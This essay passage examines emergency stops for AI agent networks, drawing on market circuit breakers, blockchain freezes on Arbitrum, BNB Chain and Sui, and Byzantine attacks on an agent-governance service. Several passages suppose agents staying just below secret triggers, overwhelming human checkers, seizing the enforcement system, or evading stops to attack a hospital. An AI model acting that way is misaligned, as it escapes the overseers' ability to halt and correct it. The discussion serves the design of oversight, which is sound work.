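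Nobody has to declare an emergency, and everyone knows in advance when trading will resume. Traders on the exchanges can't ignore the halt, because the exchanges match their orders.

Economists disagree about whether these halts calm trading or hasten the fall. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) argues that they can hasten it. Traders can't sell during a halt, so some sell early to avoid being stuck with their holdings if more bad news arrives. This "magnet effect" pushes the price towards the limit that triggers the halt. Market-wide halts are too rare to study easily. Only one occurred between 1988 and the beginning of 2020, followed by four in ten days in March 2020 (Vereckey, *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*). Chen and colleagues therefore used S&P 500 futures data from 2013 to 2020 to measure how trading changed as the market approached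 a limit. Prices became more volatile, trading increased and further falls became more likely. These changes are hard to separate entirely from the effects of the bad news that had brought the market near the limit.

Other studies found no magnet effect. Clapham (2018), in *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers*, examined 3,271 short interruptions on two major European exchanges. Trading slowed as prices approached the limit, whether or not the exchange had disclosed the limit. Research by WFE, the exchanges' own trade body, found that traders also held back just before the US halts of March 2020. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* reports that prices were more volatile immediately after those halts, but concludes that the halts helped stabilize the market overall.

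Differences in how long halts last and where the limit is set may explain some of the disagreement. Being unable to sell for a few minutes harms a trader less than being unable to sell until tomorrow. China set a tight limit of 5 percent in January 2016, and the authorities abolished the rule after trading hit the limit on two of the first four days. Chen recommends wider limits for markets that are normally volatile, and looking for direct signs of disorderly trading instead of relying on price alone.

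An agent network would have the same difficulty choosing what to measure. Suppose it pauses any seller whose customers ask for refunds on more than 5 percent of orders. The fraudulent bakery could deliver 96 percent of its cakes and steal the money for the rest, or take as many orders as possible in the hour before the refund requests arrive. An honest bakery whose oven breaks might exceed the limit.

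### Insulation and circuit breakers in an agent market

Tomašev and colleagues propose insulating an agent market from the outside world and adding circuit breakers to it. Agents would get outside data only through approved interfaces, and people would check consequential outputs, such as payments and messages to outsiders, before they took effect. Tomašev and colleagues consider a partly open market more practical than a sealed one because agents are economically valuable only if they can affect the real world. They concede that every opening is a possible escape route and that a capable system might send the human checkers more requests than they could review.

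Inside the market, software would monitor for warning signs such as a sudden rise in transactions between agents, one group taking an abnormal share of resources, or agents rapidly creating new tools. It could respond by raising transaction costs or limiting the request rate for particular agents, and in a severe case it could pause all non-essential activity. The pause would last until someone had classified the anomaly and, if necessary, contained it, rather than for a fixed time as on a stock exchange. The system would also have to track work that a stopped agent had delegated, because other agents could otherwise continue it.

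This design assumes a market operator who can see the transactions, set the limits and decide which activity is essential. Somebody also has to run the central directory, which would link each agent's key to the verified identity of its owner. Tomašev and colleagues want some triggers to remain secret, because agents might otherwise keep their activity just below the limits. An operator can keep them secret, but this would be difficult on a peer-to-peer network where every member runs the same public code.

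Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that their framework needs some central enforcement. They warn that powerful people, or the agents themselves, could take control of the enforcement system and disable it or use it to do harm. They call for safeguards to keep those in charge accountable but don't specify any. Their circuit breaker can stop activity without waiting for a human decision, but an owner still controls the rule for when to stop.

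A peer-to-peer network could instead build a breaker into each agent's software. John could limit his agent to spending $200 an hour, which would protect him if it malfunctioned. But the owner of the fraudulent bakery could delete the limit from their copy of the software.

### Dividing the power among seven people

A threshold stop requires several people to approve a halt. Suppose seven people each hold a key, and every agent's software contains the matching public keys. Someone reports the fraudulent bakery to the seven, and each checks the evidence separately. Those who agree sign a stop order. When an agent receives an order with four valid signatures, it stops dealing with the bakery. Lifting the order could require another four signatures, or the order could expire unless four holders renewed it.

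Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that any given holder is corrupted, meaning that they have taken a bribe or a thief has their key. If the holders are independent, the chance that at least four are corrupted is:

P = Σ C(7, j) × 0.05ʲ × 0.95⁷⁻ʲ, for j from 4 to 7

C(7, j) is the number of ways to choose j holders out of seven. There are 35 ways to choose four, so the chance of exactly four corrupted holders is 35 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95³, or 0.0188 percent. Adding the chances of five, six and seven brings the total to about 0.02 percent. With a single holder, there is a 5 percent chance that a corrupt person could order a wrongful stop.

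The same arithmetic applies when a stop is needed. If each holder is unreachable 10 percent of the time, the stop fails when at least four are unreachable at once, which happens about 0.27 percent of the time. With a single holder, the stop would fail 10 percent of the time. The next table shows how the number of required signatures affects the two risks.

| Signatures required | Chance that corrupt holders can order a wrongful stop | Chance that too few holders are reachable |
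|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 10% |
| 2 of 7 | 4.4% | Less than 0.001% |
| 4 of 7 | 0.02% | 0.27% |
| 6 of 7 | 0.00001% | 15% |

Corrupt holders can also refuse to sign. If 15 percent of holders are unreachable or unwilling, a stop that needs four of seven signatures fails about 1.2 percent of the time.

These figures depend heavily on the holders being independent of one another. If all seven holders use the same software to store their keys, and there is a 1 percent chance that a thief finds a flaw in it, the risk of a wrongful stop rises from 0.02 percent to slightly more than 1 percent. Pressure can have the same effect as a shared flaw. Seven holders who live in one country have to obey the same courts, and seven who work for companies funded by one foundation may be reluctant to oppose it.

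### Arbitrum's council of twelve

Arbitrum, a blockchain network built on top of Ethereum, has a threshold stop. Nine of the twelve members of its Security Council can together change the network's core programs immediately, without a wider vote. The council used this power after Kelp DAO, a cryptocurrency service, lost about $292 million in a theft that index.vn (2026) dates to April 18, 2026.

Late on April 20, US time, the council froze 30,766 ether linked to the theft, worth about $71.1 million according to The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026). Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) explains that the council temporarily changed a contract so that it could send a transaction as if it were the thief, moved the money to an address that only Arbitrum's governance can unlock, and restored the original contract.

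Most people who replied to the announcement welcomed the result, but several asked what would prevent the council from doing the same to someone else. One pointed out that if the council can impersonate a thief, it can impersonate anyone who uses that part of the network. Others wanted published rules on when the council may act and whether the authorities can ask it to. The council had coordinated with law enforcement before moving the money.

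Reversing the freeze took much longer than imposing it. Arbitrum's token holders voted to release the money to a fund for the victims, with 90.96 percent in favour, according to The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* (2026). Bankless calculated that a further vote and several compulsory waiting periods would add 35 days. Meanwhile, people with unpaid court awards against North Korea claimed the money, saying it belonged to North Korean hackers. Their lawyer, Gerstein, in *[Constitutional] AIP*, posted a restraining notice from a New York court on Arbitrum's forum. Although thousands of voters shared control of the funds, they were still within reach of the court, which, according to index.vn, later allowed the transfer without settling who was entitled to the money.

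The council needed about two days to act after the theft. A second post by Arbitrum, also titled *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), describes a case in May in which no money was at risk and the council finished its work about 66 hours after hearing of the problem. Two days may be acceptable when the target is money sitting in a wallet, but a group of agents that doubled every six hours would grow 256-fold in that time.

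### The BNB Chain halt

Blockchains without a formal emergency council have also stopped. BNB Chain, launched by the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, relies on validators, who run the computers that check transactions and add them to the shared record. On October 6, 2022, an attacker forged a proof that caused a bridge, a program for moving assets between blockchains, to release 2 million units of the network's BNB currency, worth an estimated $566 million to $586 million.

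The attacker took the money in two equal parts, which *BSC Token Hub Hit By $586 Million Bridge Hack* (2022) puts at 6:26 p.m. and 8:43 p.m. UTC. BNB Chain (2022) reports that it then contacted validators "one by one". There were 44, 26 of them active, and their different time zones slowed the process. A service log, Pingoru's *Scorechain incident* (2022), records that the network had stopped by 11:04 p.m., more than four and a half hours after the attack began. A halt within two hours of the first withdrawal would have prevented the second, which was half of the theft.

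The halt still saved most of the money. The Block's *BNB Chain resumes service after hacker siphons at least $100 million* reports that about $127 million had moved to other blockchains, while nearly $429 million remained on BNB Chain, where the attacker could no longer move it. Validators installed an update that blocked the attacker's address, and the network restarted the next morning after roughly seven and a half hours in which nobody could use it.

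According to Blockworks' *What It Takes to Halt a ‘Decentralized’ Blockchain Like Binance*, 19 of the 26 validators took part in the halt. Binance's chief executive had publicly asked all of them to suspend the network. Zak Cole, a blockchain engineer, told Blockworks that the speed of the halt worried him. He thought stopping a blockchain should take a lot of coordination among people whose identities are ideally unknown, so that nobody can easily pressure them into censorship. BNB Chain said that decentralized chains "are not designed to be stopped". Cole compared the halt with the response to a $60 million theft on Ethereum in 2016, when a much larger group debated for weeks before reversing the transactions.

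### How Sui's validators froze stolen funds

Sui's validators used something close to a shared revocation list. On May 22, 2025, an attacker stole about $223 million from Cetus, an exchange that runs on the Sui blockchain. The Sui Foundation, which supports the network, coordinated with the validators, and each one updated a configuration file on its own computers to refuse transactions from the attacker's addresses. This required neither a formal vote nor a change to the network's rules, according to Blockworks' *$160M in stolen funds puts Sui’s decentralization to the test*.

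The attack began at about 10:31 a.m. UTC. According to a timeline published by ITC.ua, Cetus closed its main trading pools 27 minutes later, and validators began refusing the attacker's transactions at 12:50 p.m. Sui had slightly more than 100 validators at the time, and BeInCrypto reports that more than a third of them refused the transactions. A third can be enough because a Sui transaction needs approval from validators representing more than two-thirds of the stake, the tokens that people have committed to them. The freeze held about $162 million. The other $60 million or so had already gone to other blockchains, where Sui's validators had no power, as wublock points out in *How Did Sui Freeze $160M from a Hacker?*.

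The freeze was much narrower than BNB Chain's halt, since it affected only two wallets and everyone else could keep trading. But critics saw the same weakness in both. Four Pillars asks whether a network is still censorship-resistant if a foundation and a group of validators can block a thief. Others feared that regulators would demand freezes on people they disliked. The Sui Foundation replied that it could not block addresses or control validators. That is technically true, but Blockworks notes that a validator needed a stake of 30 million SUI, about $114 million, and might find it hard to ignore the Foundation's suggestions.

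Returning the money raised a further objection because it meant moving funds without the key to the account that held them. Mysten Labs, which developed Sui, proposed code that would allow this but withdrew it within hours after a backlash. The Sui Foundation then organized a vote, excluding its own stake. Validators with 90.9 percent of the stake approved an upgrade that permitted only two transactions, one for each of the attacker's addresses.

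The recovered money went to a wallet that required four of six keys. Cetus, the Foundation and the security auditor OtterSec held two keys each, so any two of the three organizations could move the money.

Small groups of operators halted BNB Chain and froze funds on Sui within hours, although both networks described themselves as decentralized. The same method would not work on most agent networks. A blockchain keeps one shared record, and its validators have to agree on what goes into it, so a large enough minority can block a transaction for everyone. Agents that exchange messages directly don't need anyone else's agreement. If a third of them refuse to deal with a fraudulent bakery, the other two-thirds can still buy from it. Validators could block the bakery's payments only if it took them on a blockchain.

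### When the service that manages the list is compromised

Agents that share a revocation list usually rely on a service to receive updates. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) examines what happens when an attacker controls part of such a service. Engineers call a participant Byzantine if it may fail or misbehave in any way, including by lying.

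Their test case was SAGA, a system for governing agents in which a central service called the Provider keeps a register of users and agents. To reach a bakery's agent, John's agent first contacts the Provider, which checks whether the bakery's rules allow this. If they do, the Provider supplies the address of the bakery's agent and a one-time key. The two agents use the key to create a pass that lasts for a limited time or number of requests, after which John's agent has to contact the Provider again. A revoked agent would therefore be unable to make new contacts, but would keep existing ones until their passes ran out.

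A compromised Provider can admit users without checking who they are, leak their data, connect agents that should be kept apart, or block honest ones. The most serious failure for an emergency stop is a false confirmation. An owner orders the Provider to revoke an agent, and the Provider discards the order but confirms that it has complied. The owner then has no reason to try anything else, so the agent keeps running. Laws and colleagues carried out 16 attacks covering six kinds of failure, then compared four remedies.

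| Remedy | How it works | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Voting copies | Several copies of the Provider must agree on each action | About 1% of the original throughput |
| Monitoring | A trusted observer compares each request with the resulting change in the database | About 95% of the original throughput |
| Auditing | Users send test requests whose correct results they know | About 85% of the original throughput |
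| Hybrid | Voting copies protect the most sensitive agents, and cheaper methods protect the rest | As little as twice the original delay |

Voting copies offer the strongest protection for the list itself, though they can't stop a corrupt copy from leaking data. Tolerating f copies that give false answers requires 3f + 1 copies in total. With four copies, for example, the system must be able to proceed after three answers, because the fourth may never arrive. If one of the three is false, the two correct answers still outvote it.

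The delay for a single contact is modest, even though throughput falls to 1 percent. In a test with agents in Europe and Asia, voting copies took about 2.5 seconds to arrange a contact, compared with 0.3 seconds for the original system. Model computation took between 8 and 34 seconds during the same tasks. Low throughput would matter more on a network where millions of agents needed to make new contacts every minute.

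Auditing is cheaper but slower to catch rare misbehaviour. Suppose that users run a cycle of m tests every δ seconds, the Provider corrupts a share α of requests, and a test detects a corrupted request with probability q. The average time to detection is:

T = δ / (1 − (1 − αq)ᵐ)

With four perfect tests every 15 seconds, a Provider that corrupts 30 percent of requests lasts about 20 seconds, while one that corrupts a single request in 10,000 lasts more than ten hours. The formula also assumes that the Provider treats everyone alike. A Provider that protected only the fraudulent bakery would pass every audit, because auditors test their own agents.

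Monitoring would be better at catching a single discarded revocation because it checks every request. In experiments by Laws and colleagues, it detected all the attacks after a brief delay. But Laws and colleagues have the cloud company that hosts the Provider run the monitor, so monitoring has low overhead partly because it moves trust from one company to another. Voting copies can avoid this only if different organizations run them. If one company owns all four, they protect against an intruder who breaks into one copy, but not against the company's own decisions or a court order addressed to it.

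### Members who never adopt the stop

Local refusal needs no service. If John's cake never arrives, he can tell his agent to reject the bakery's key from then on. Nobody can overrule him, and a mistake harms only him and one bakery. But unless John shares what he knows, each of the other customers has to discover the problem separately. If he publishes a list, others have to decide whether to trust it, since a rival bakery could publish one too.

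Members may also have commercial reasons to stay out of a shared stop. Safety checks cost money and slow agents down, and during a halt, customers may turn to sellers that keep trading. Tomašev and colleagues warn that careful agents could lose business to careless ones. They suggest safety certificates that let an agent charge more, and deposits that an agent would forfeit for malicious or negligent behaviour. Members could go further and deal only with agents that prove they run software containing the stop, perhaps through remote attestation. That would pressure honest sellers to join, but it would also give power to whoever decides which software qualifies.

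Hu and Rong argue that rules for decentralized AI should be built into the infrastructure that agents use, because there may be nobody to obey an order later. The rules would then apply to the people who build that infrastructure. Hu and Rong say this kind of control should be legitimate, transparent and open to challenge, and should not let one group dominate others. They note that a collective override is still possible when several key holders share control or decisions are put to a vote, although few people may vote and the richest token holders may outvote the rest.

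Built-in rules constrain an agent only while it needs the infrastructure that contains them. A sealed agent with its own funds could use a different network or no network at all. Excluding it from a market wouldn't stop it from breaking into a hospital's computers, because it doesn't need the hospital to accept its key.

An emergency stop can fail to halt harmful agents even if nearly every agent adopts it. If 99 percent of 10,000 agents adopted one, 100 would not, and the owners of harmful agents have the most reason to refuse. The other 9,900 can't switch those agents off by voting or maintaining a list. Someone still has to find the machines they run on and have the authority to unplug them.
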